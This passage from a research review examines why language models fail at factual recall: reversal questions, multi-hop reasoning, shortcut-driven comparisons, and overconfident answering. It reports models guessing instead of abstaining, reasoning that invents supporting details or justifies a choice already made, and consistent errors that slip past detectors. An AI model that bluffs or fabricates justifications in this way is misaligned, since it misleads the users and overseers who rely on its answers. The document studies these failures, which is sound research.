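*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. Oasis had one first gig, but many bands may have had theirs at the Boardwalk, so the reversed question needs a word like "famous". Calderon and colleagues added such details where necessary and discarded facts that had no suitable reverse question.

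Twelve of their 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked in reverse, 9 percentage points less than when asked directly. But this disadvantage disappeared with multiple-choice questions. Given four bands to choose from, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but can't always produce it in reverse.

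A simpler explanation is that a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists "Oasis" as an option. The model can then start from Oasis and recall the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned, without needing a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. The result shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence against a shared, two-way store. They studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words in a text and having the model fill them in. These methods worked only if the training made the model predict the first entity as well as the second. Even then, the models' internal representations suggested that the models stored the two directions separately. The results suggest that a model needs practice at producing "Oasis" from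 "the Boardwalk", though they may not carry over to ordinary chat models because the experiments used special training methods.

A larger model may not overcome the reversal curse just by storing more facts. In Calderon and colleagues' study, stronger models made fewer of their errors on facts where they failed questions in both directions, and their most common problem was facts where they failed only the reverse questions.

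### What thinking recovers

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, even though recalling something like where Oasis first played requires no calculation. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model reach facts it has stored, rather than work them out from others. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

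Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps models recall facts. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Although this text contains no information, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On one question, the model recognised the chemist Mary Engle Pennington but gave 2019 as the year she entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With the repeated sentence, it gave the correct year, 2018. The extra tokens seem to give the model more computation to find the fact, but on this question set the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined.

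The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, as measured by whether at least one of many answers was correct. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal once it had a list of the first nine. Recalling Oasis's early history in Manchester might similarly help a model name the Boardwalk.

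But a model can also get these intermediate facts wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably make both false recalled facts and wrong answers more likely, which would exaggerate the difference. Among answers to the same question, those whose thinking contained a false fact were still correct less often, but the gap was smaller.

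Whether small models gain as much from thinking depends on how researchers measure the gain. Gekhman and colleagues gave each of three models up to 100 attempts and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. By this measure, the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, had the largest relative gains. Calderon and colleagues required most of the answers to be correct, and found that thinking recovered only about 21% of the encoded facts that Gemma 3 27B had failed to recall directly, compared with 64% for GPT-5.

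Training is another likely reason. Developers trained Qwen3 and GPT-5 to think, but Gemma 3 was only following an instruction to reason step by step. That instruction made the 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma models more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight tries, but less likely to give it consistently. Asking a small model to reason step by step may therefore only make its answers more varied.

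Even models trained to reason don't make full use of reasoning when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that telling these models to think step by step improved their recall, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Further training on factual questions can also improve recall.

### Questions that need two facts

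To answer "When did the club where Oasis played their first gig open?", a model has to recall the Boardwalk, which the question doesn't name, and then its opening date. A model can answer each part separately and still fail on the combined question. For example, it might give the year Oasis formed, which is about the right band but isn't the date requested. Ofir Press and colleagues named this problem the compositionality gap in 2023.

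Some correct answers come from shortcuts. If the question asks which city the club is in, a model can answer "Manchester" because the word often appears near "Oasis", without recalling the club. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

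In controlled experiments with small models, size made no difference. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) trained models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. All three models answered 93% to 94% of single-fact questions correctly. On questions such as "When was X's friend born?", all three scored 1%, about chance.

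When the researchers added examples of combined facts to the smallest model's initial training, it answered up to 76% of new two-step questions about people who had appeared in those examples, but still only 1% to 2% of questions about everyone else. Karmim and colleagues conclude that performance depends on exposure to such examples, not capacity, and they cite Press and colleagues' finding that the gap persisted up to 175 billion parameters. But their own largest model is tiny by current standards, so their experiments can't rule out that very large models learn a more general method.

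A possible cause is that the lower and upper layers of the network learn different jobs. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zili Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on invented symbols. By layer 5, the model had found the linking entity, the equivalent of the Boardwalk, and the upper layers then had to look up a fact about it. But when facts had appeared only on their own in training, the lower layers had always looked them up, and the upper layers had learned only to turn the result into an answer. When the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the text through them twice, the model could combine these facts too.

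Small models can have difficulty combining facts even when they don't have to recall them. In a later instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave models a prompt containing three people's birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When asked for Bob's birth year without intermediate steps, the best models with 8 billion parameters were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

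Much stronger models do considerably better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested released models on facts they had probably learned in training, with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
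| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, so guessing can't explain the higher results. Filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question, raised the scores reported for Opus 4 and Gemini. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two facts and Opus 17%. As with the repeated "Let me think.", the extra tokens help even though they contain no information about the answer.

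These results are evidence that models can sometimes combine facts silently, but they don't isolate the effect of size. The developers haven't published the models' sizes, and Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off its thinking, so Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any response with visible reasoning. There is a small chance that some of the remaining responses used hidden reasoning.

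How a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models, including GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. Tests on invented facts may therefore underestimate what models can do with facts from their initial training.

### Choosing between two entities

A model can also fail to use facts it has. Croke Park in Dublin holds about 82,000 people, and Old Trafford in Manchester about 74,000. A model may give both figures correctly when asked for each, yet choose Old Trafford when asked which stadium is larger.

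In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), Lehmann, Lee and colleagues studied how ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters choose between two entities. They asked each model to compare pairs on ten kinds of number, including stadium capacities, river lengths and city populations, using six wordings and both orders of each pair. Separately, they asked for each entity's number and checked which choice those numbers implied.

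Comparing the capacities a model gave for two stadiums identified the larger one substantially more often than asking the model which was larger. Bigger models were better at choosing the larger stadium, but they didn't always give more accurate capacities. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate capacities than some much bigger models, but chose less accurately.

Three shortcuts influenced the choices: the order of the names, the popularity of the entities, and how closely each name is associated with words such as "longest" or "largest" in ordinary text. Famous things are often large, so the researchers selected questions in which each shortcut pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the others. They then calculated a risk ratio for each one:

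RR = accuracy when the shortcut points to the right answer ÷ accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the shortcut has no effect. Order had the strongest effect of the three in every model. Qwen3 1.7B had an order ratio of almost 2, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position it favoured. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. Both effects persisted in the largest models.

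The same ratio for the models' own numbers reached about 1.5 in the largest models. Lehmann and colleagues see this as a sign that larger models rely more on their stored knowledge, but they warn against comparing ratios between models. The ratio depends on a model's accuracy when the cue is misleading. If that accuracy is 80%, for example, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, however much the model relies on the cue.

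Two other tests support their conclusion better. In one, they trained a simple statistical model to predict each language model's choices from the shortcuts alone. For the smallest language models, it predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. For the larger ones, the numbers predicted the choices better, though the shortcuts still predicted many of them.

The other test used questions where the numbers and the shortcuts gave different answers. The 32B models' answers tended to match their numbers when these were accurate and far apart, and the shortcuts when they were not. The 7B and 8B models showed no such pattern, and their answers often matched a shortcut even when their numbers were good. This explains how a larger model can make better comparisons without having more accurate facts. It is also evidence that size can improve the use of stored knowledge, but the evidence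 covers only comparisons of numbers and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Thinking made the Qwen3 models' comparisons 5 to 9 points more accurate. Their choices also agreed with their own numbers more often, but still far from always. The researchers read some of the thinking and found that the model sometimes chose first and then gave numbers to justify its choice. In other cases, the numbers differed from those the same model had given when asked directly. For example, a model comparing the two stadiums might choose Old Trafford and then give it a capacity of 90,000.

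## Whether larger models are more confident when they are wrong

A model that wrongly names the Haçienda as the venue of Oasis's first gig does less harm if it marks the answer as uncertain, and would do less still if it declined to answer. People who complain that larger models are more confidently wrong may mean that these models decline to answer less often, that they express less uncertainty when they do answer, or that their errors are harder to detect. A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, it could answer every question but give an accurate probability that each answer is correct.

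The complaint that larger models are more confident when they are wrong became well known through a 2024 *Nature* paper by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, "Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable". They found that early models often avoided a question, while larger models with more post-training more often gave a plausible wrong answer. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. It also combines two changes, size and training to follow instructions, and later evidence suggests that the training has more effect than size on whether a model abstains.

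### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain why a model might answer a question when it doesn't know the answer.

After initial training, a model can only guess at arbitrary facts that were missing from its training text, such as an obscure person's birthday. The share of facts that appear exactly once can be used to estimate the share that are missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This limit applies to models of any size, because extra parameters can't supply a date that the text doesn't contain. However, it assumes that the model's probabilities still match the training text, and post-training can change them by teaching the model to say "I don't know".

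Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training doesn't do enough to teach models to admit uncertainty, because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The expected score for answering is then p, while abstaining always scores 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs L points, the expected score becomes:

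p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only if p exceeds L/(1 + L), so the penalty must be t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score with a 30% chance of being right | Expected score with an 80% chance | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 | 75% |
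| 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 | 90% |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing by small models as much as by large ones, so it gives no reason to expect larger models to guess more. With a fixed confidence threshold of 50%, a model that knows more facts should answer more questions, so a fall in abstention isn't always a fault. The model is overconfident only if it also answers questions on which its chance of being right is below 50%.

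### Telling models what a mistake costs

In a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in each question. A model could then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

They tried this with four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. This is good evidence that large models can be overconfident, but the test included no small models for comparison.

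The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows the results for questions that didn't include a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from Kalai and colleagues' published scores.

| Model | Correct | Correct with the check | Wrong | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
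| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer about a third of the questions, and Grok 4 declined about 4%.

### Do larger models abstain less?

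AA-Omniscience is a better test of this than most benchmarks because it penalises wrong answers and covers models of many sizes. Jackson and colleagues told each model that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer. Their index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so a model that declined every question would score zero. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above that.

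Among models with published sizes, larger ones were clearly more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better index than other models of similar or greater size. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, had a relatively low hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for the much more accurate GPT-5. These results fit with what Kirichenko and colleagues found, which is that Llama models abstained about equally often at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

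By late 2026, models at both ends of the size range had very low hallucination rates. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, though this doesn't mean that the model knows much. In October, the company removed questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest rate on the remaining questions, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the highest index, 54, so a leading model can know a great deal and still abstain often.

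Anthropic's Claude models showed a different pattern. The table shows results on the original questions, including the figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in September for the two Fable models. The figures for wrong answers, and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus, are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Hallucination rate |
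|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 72.6% |

Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it fails to find the right answer, it is much more likely than Claude 4.1 Opus to give a wrong one instead of abstaining. Compared with Fable 5, it gained 1.8 correct answers and 1.8 wrong ones per 100 questions, so its index score stayed the same. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the index than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

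Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, and it changes their training from one to the next, so this trend isn't evidence about size. A developer's own hallucination figures may also measure something different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed GPT-6 Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model. The company also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Those rates come from a different test and can't be compared with the ones from AA-Omniscience.

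### Longer reasoning and the decision to answer

The same model may abstain after a little reasoning and answer wrongly after a lot. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 models factual questions at several reasoning lengths, without access to search. They measured wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. The table shows the approximate change on SimpleQA with longer reasoning:

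| Model | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | +15 points |
| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −12 points |

Accuracy usually changed much less. For o4-mini, it stayed almost the same even when the model wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens.

Most of the change in wrong answers came from models answering more or fewer questions. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned more, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. Of the questions Grok-3 mini stopped getting wrong, it abstained on 93% and answered the rest correctly.

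In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year a researcher received an honour. It abstained when it reasoned only a little, but with more reasoning it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, citing details it had made up, and gave that wrong year as its answer. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for existing beliefs.

They also found that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weaker evidence that the model settles on an answer too soon, because the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers probably appeared after more reasoning than at low effort.

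Longer reasoning can therefore make a model more willing to answer without making it larger. This is consistent with the evidence that thinking helps models recall facts, because those experiments mostly compared some thinking with none, while Zhao and colleagues compared more thinking with less. Prompt wording also matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues told most models to answer only when sure, but left out that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them decline over 80% of the questions.

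### Do larger models hedge less?

In the tests with invented software packages, stronger models warned users more often than weaker ones did. Stated confidence scores also give little support to the idea that small models are less overconfident. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, asked models to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. On SimpleQA, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was the worst calibrated. It answered 6.2% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.821, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 88%.

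Wu and colleagues then trained this model to state its confidence more accurately, using the reward:

reward = 2pc − p²

Here p is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the average reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. Exaggerating confidence therefore lowers the average reward. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gives −0.27.

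The model was trained only on mathematics, then tested on SimpleQA. In the table, AUROC measures how well the model's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
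| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

The trained model's calibration error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but this is a low standard. Its error was 0.459 and its accuracy was 5.8%, which suggests that it still stated about 50% confidence on average. It could have had almost no calibration error by stating 6% for every answer, but that would not help a user decide which answers to trust. The rise in AUROC is therefore more impressive. After training, the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Grok 4's, but not as well as GPT-5's.

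This shows that a model can become better at judging its answers without learning more facts. Wu and colleagues gave this training only to the 4B model, so the result doesn't show that small models are naturally better at it. They also tried a method closer to Kalai's proposal, stating a confidence threshold in each prompt and basing the penalty for errors on that threshold during training. The resulting model declined to answer too many questions and barely changed its behavior when the threshold changed.

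### Errors that lead to more errors

All of these tests use separate questions. In a long answer, a model also reads what it has already written, so one mistake can lead to another. For example, if a biography of Dick Hanley the swimmer gives him the other Hanley's football career, the next sentences may add facts about that career.

Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that such errors build up faster in larger models. The study covers 11 models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families. A version of Claude with web search checked each claim in their answers, and a statistical model estimated how the error rate changed over the course of an answer.

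The paper reports the rise relative to the starting error rate. The first two columns below give the published figures for Qwen3 biographies. The final error rates are calculated from these figures and are approximate because the figures come from two different statistical fits.

| Model | Wrong at the start | Relative rise | Wrong at the end | Odds of an error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
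| Qwen3 0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 99% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 36% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45% | 5.2 |

The largest model ends with less than half the error rate of the smallest. Its relative rise is so large mainly because it starts with few errors. A model that starts with a 97% error rate can only rise to 100%, a relative increase of about 3%. The paper's headline figure of a 39-fold increase compares the relative rises for the 1.7B and 32B models.

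The last column compares the models more fairly because odds, the number of wrong claims for each correct one, have no upper limit. The odds rise most for the 4B model, and the rise doesn't grow steadily with size. It is still larger for the 32B model than for the two smallest, so the effect may be real, but it is much less regular than the paper's title suggests. In the OLMo family, the relative rise for biographies was 63% at 7 billion parameters and 25% at 32 billion, though the second figure is uncertain enough that the odds may not have risen at all.

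Errors tend to follow one another, especially in the larger model. In the 0.6B Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong claim as after a correct one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. But the 8B model was still less likely to be wrong in both cases. After a correct claim, its error rate was 29%, compared with 74% for the 0.6B model. The ratios imply that after a wrong claim, the error rates were about 50% for the 8B model and 80% for the 0.6B model.

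To explain the pattern, Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a larger model, called the oracle:

δ = log(model's probability) − log(oracle's probability)

If the model gives "1936" a probability of 0.40 and the oracle gives it 0.04, δ is about 2.3. The average of δ over the tokens the model might choose measures how far the two models disagree overall. The variance of δ, which Chakrabarti calls risk, is high when they disagree much more about some tokens than about others. The average of δ² is the square of the average δ plus the variance.

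Risk made up 31% of this total in the 1.7B model and 49% in the 14B model. However, both parts shrank as models grew, so risk was a larger share of a smaller total. After a model's first false claim, its uncertainty about the next token halved within one token, while its disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve. The model could therefore write the next few words confidently while its disagreement with the oracle was still high.

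In an experiment on six models, Chakrabarti made tokens with unusual values of δ less likely once an answer had started to go wrong, which removed 35% to 74% of the later errors. This is evidence that many of these errors are avoidable, but some of the improvement may come from the oracle's greater knowledge, because its probabilities determined which tokens to suppress. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the method also requires running a stronger model alongside.

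### Are larger models' errors harder to detect?

One common detector, semantic entropy, has a model generate several answers and groups those that mean the same thing:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. If all the answers agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is about 0.69. A high H means the model may be guessing, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also has an H of 0.

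Chakrabarti measured semantic entropy for false claims in long answers, separating the first error in each run from the errors that directly followed it. The last column is calculated from the number of claims of each kind.

| Model | First error | Errors that follow | Share of errors that follow another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 86% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 79% |
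| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 69% |

In every model, the warning was about 30% weaker for errors that followed another error, likely because the first error makes the story more definite, which leaves the model less uncertain. The warning was also weaker in the 8B model than in the 0.6B model for both kinds of error.

That alone doesn't make the larger model's errors harder to detect. A detector has to separate false claims from true ones, and the table covers only false claims. If semantic entropy fell just as much for true claims, the detector would work as well on the larger model as on the smaller one. The errors with lower semantic entropy also make up a smaller share of the total in larger models.

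Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Too Consistent to Detect*. As models grew, they made far fewer errors that changed from one sample to the next, but the number of errors they repeated every time stayed level or rose. Detectors had particular difficulty with these repeated errors. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them escape detection, as the work on associated hallucinations also suggests. But detectors that use a model's internal states don't always do worse on larger models. On TruthfulQA, the best probe did better on a 72B model than on a 4B one.

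A detector's score doesn't measure how often wrong answers mislead readers, or whether readers miss more of a larger model's errors. A fluent answer with a real person's name and a plausible date could easily mislead someone. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check answers and found that they often overlooked errors on difficult questions, but that could be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the size of the models. To separate the two, readers would need to check wrong answers from small and large models to the same questions, without knowing which model wrote them.
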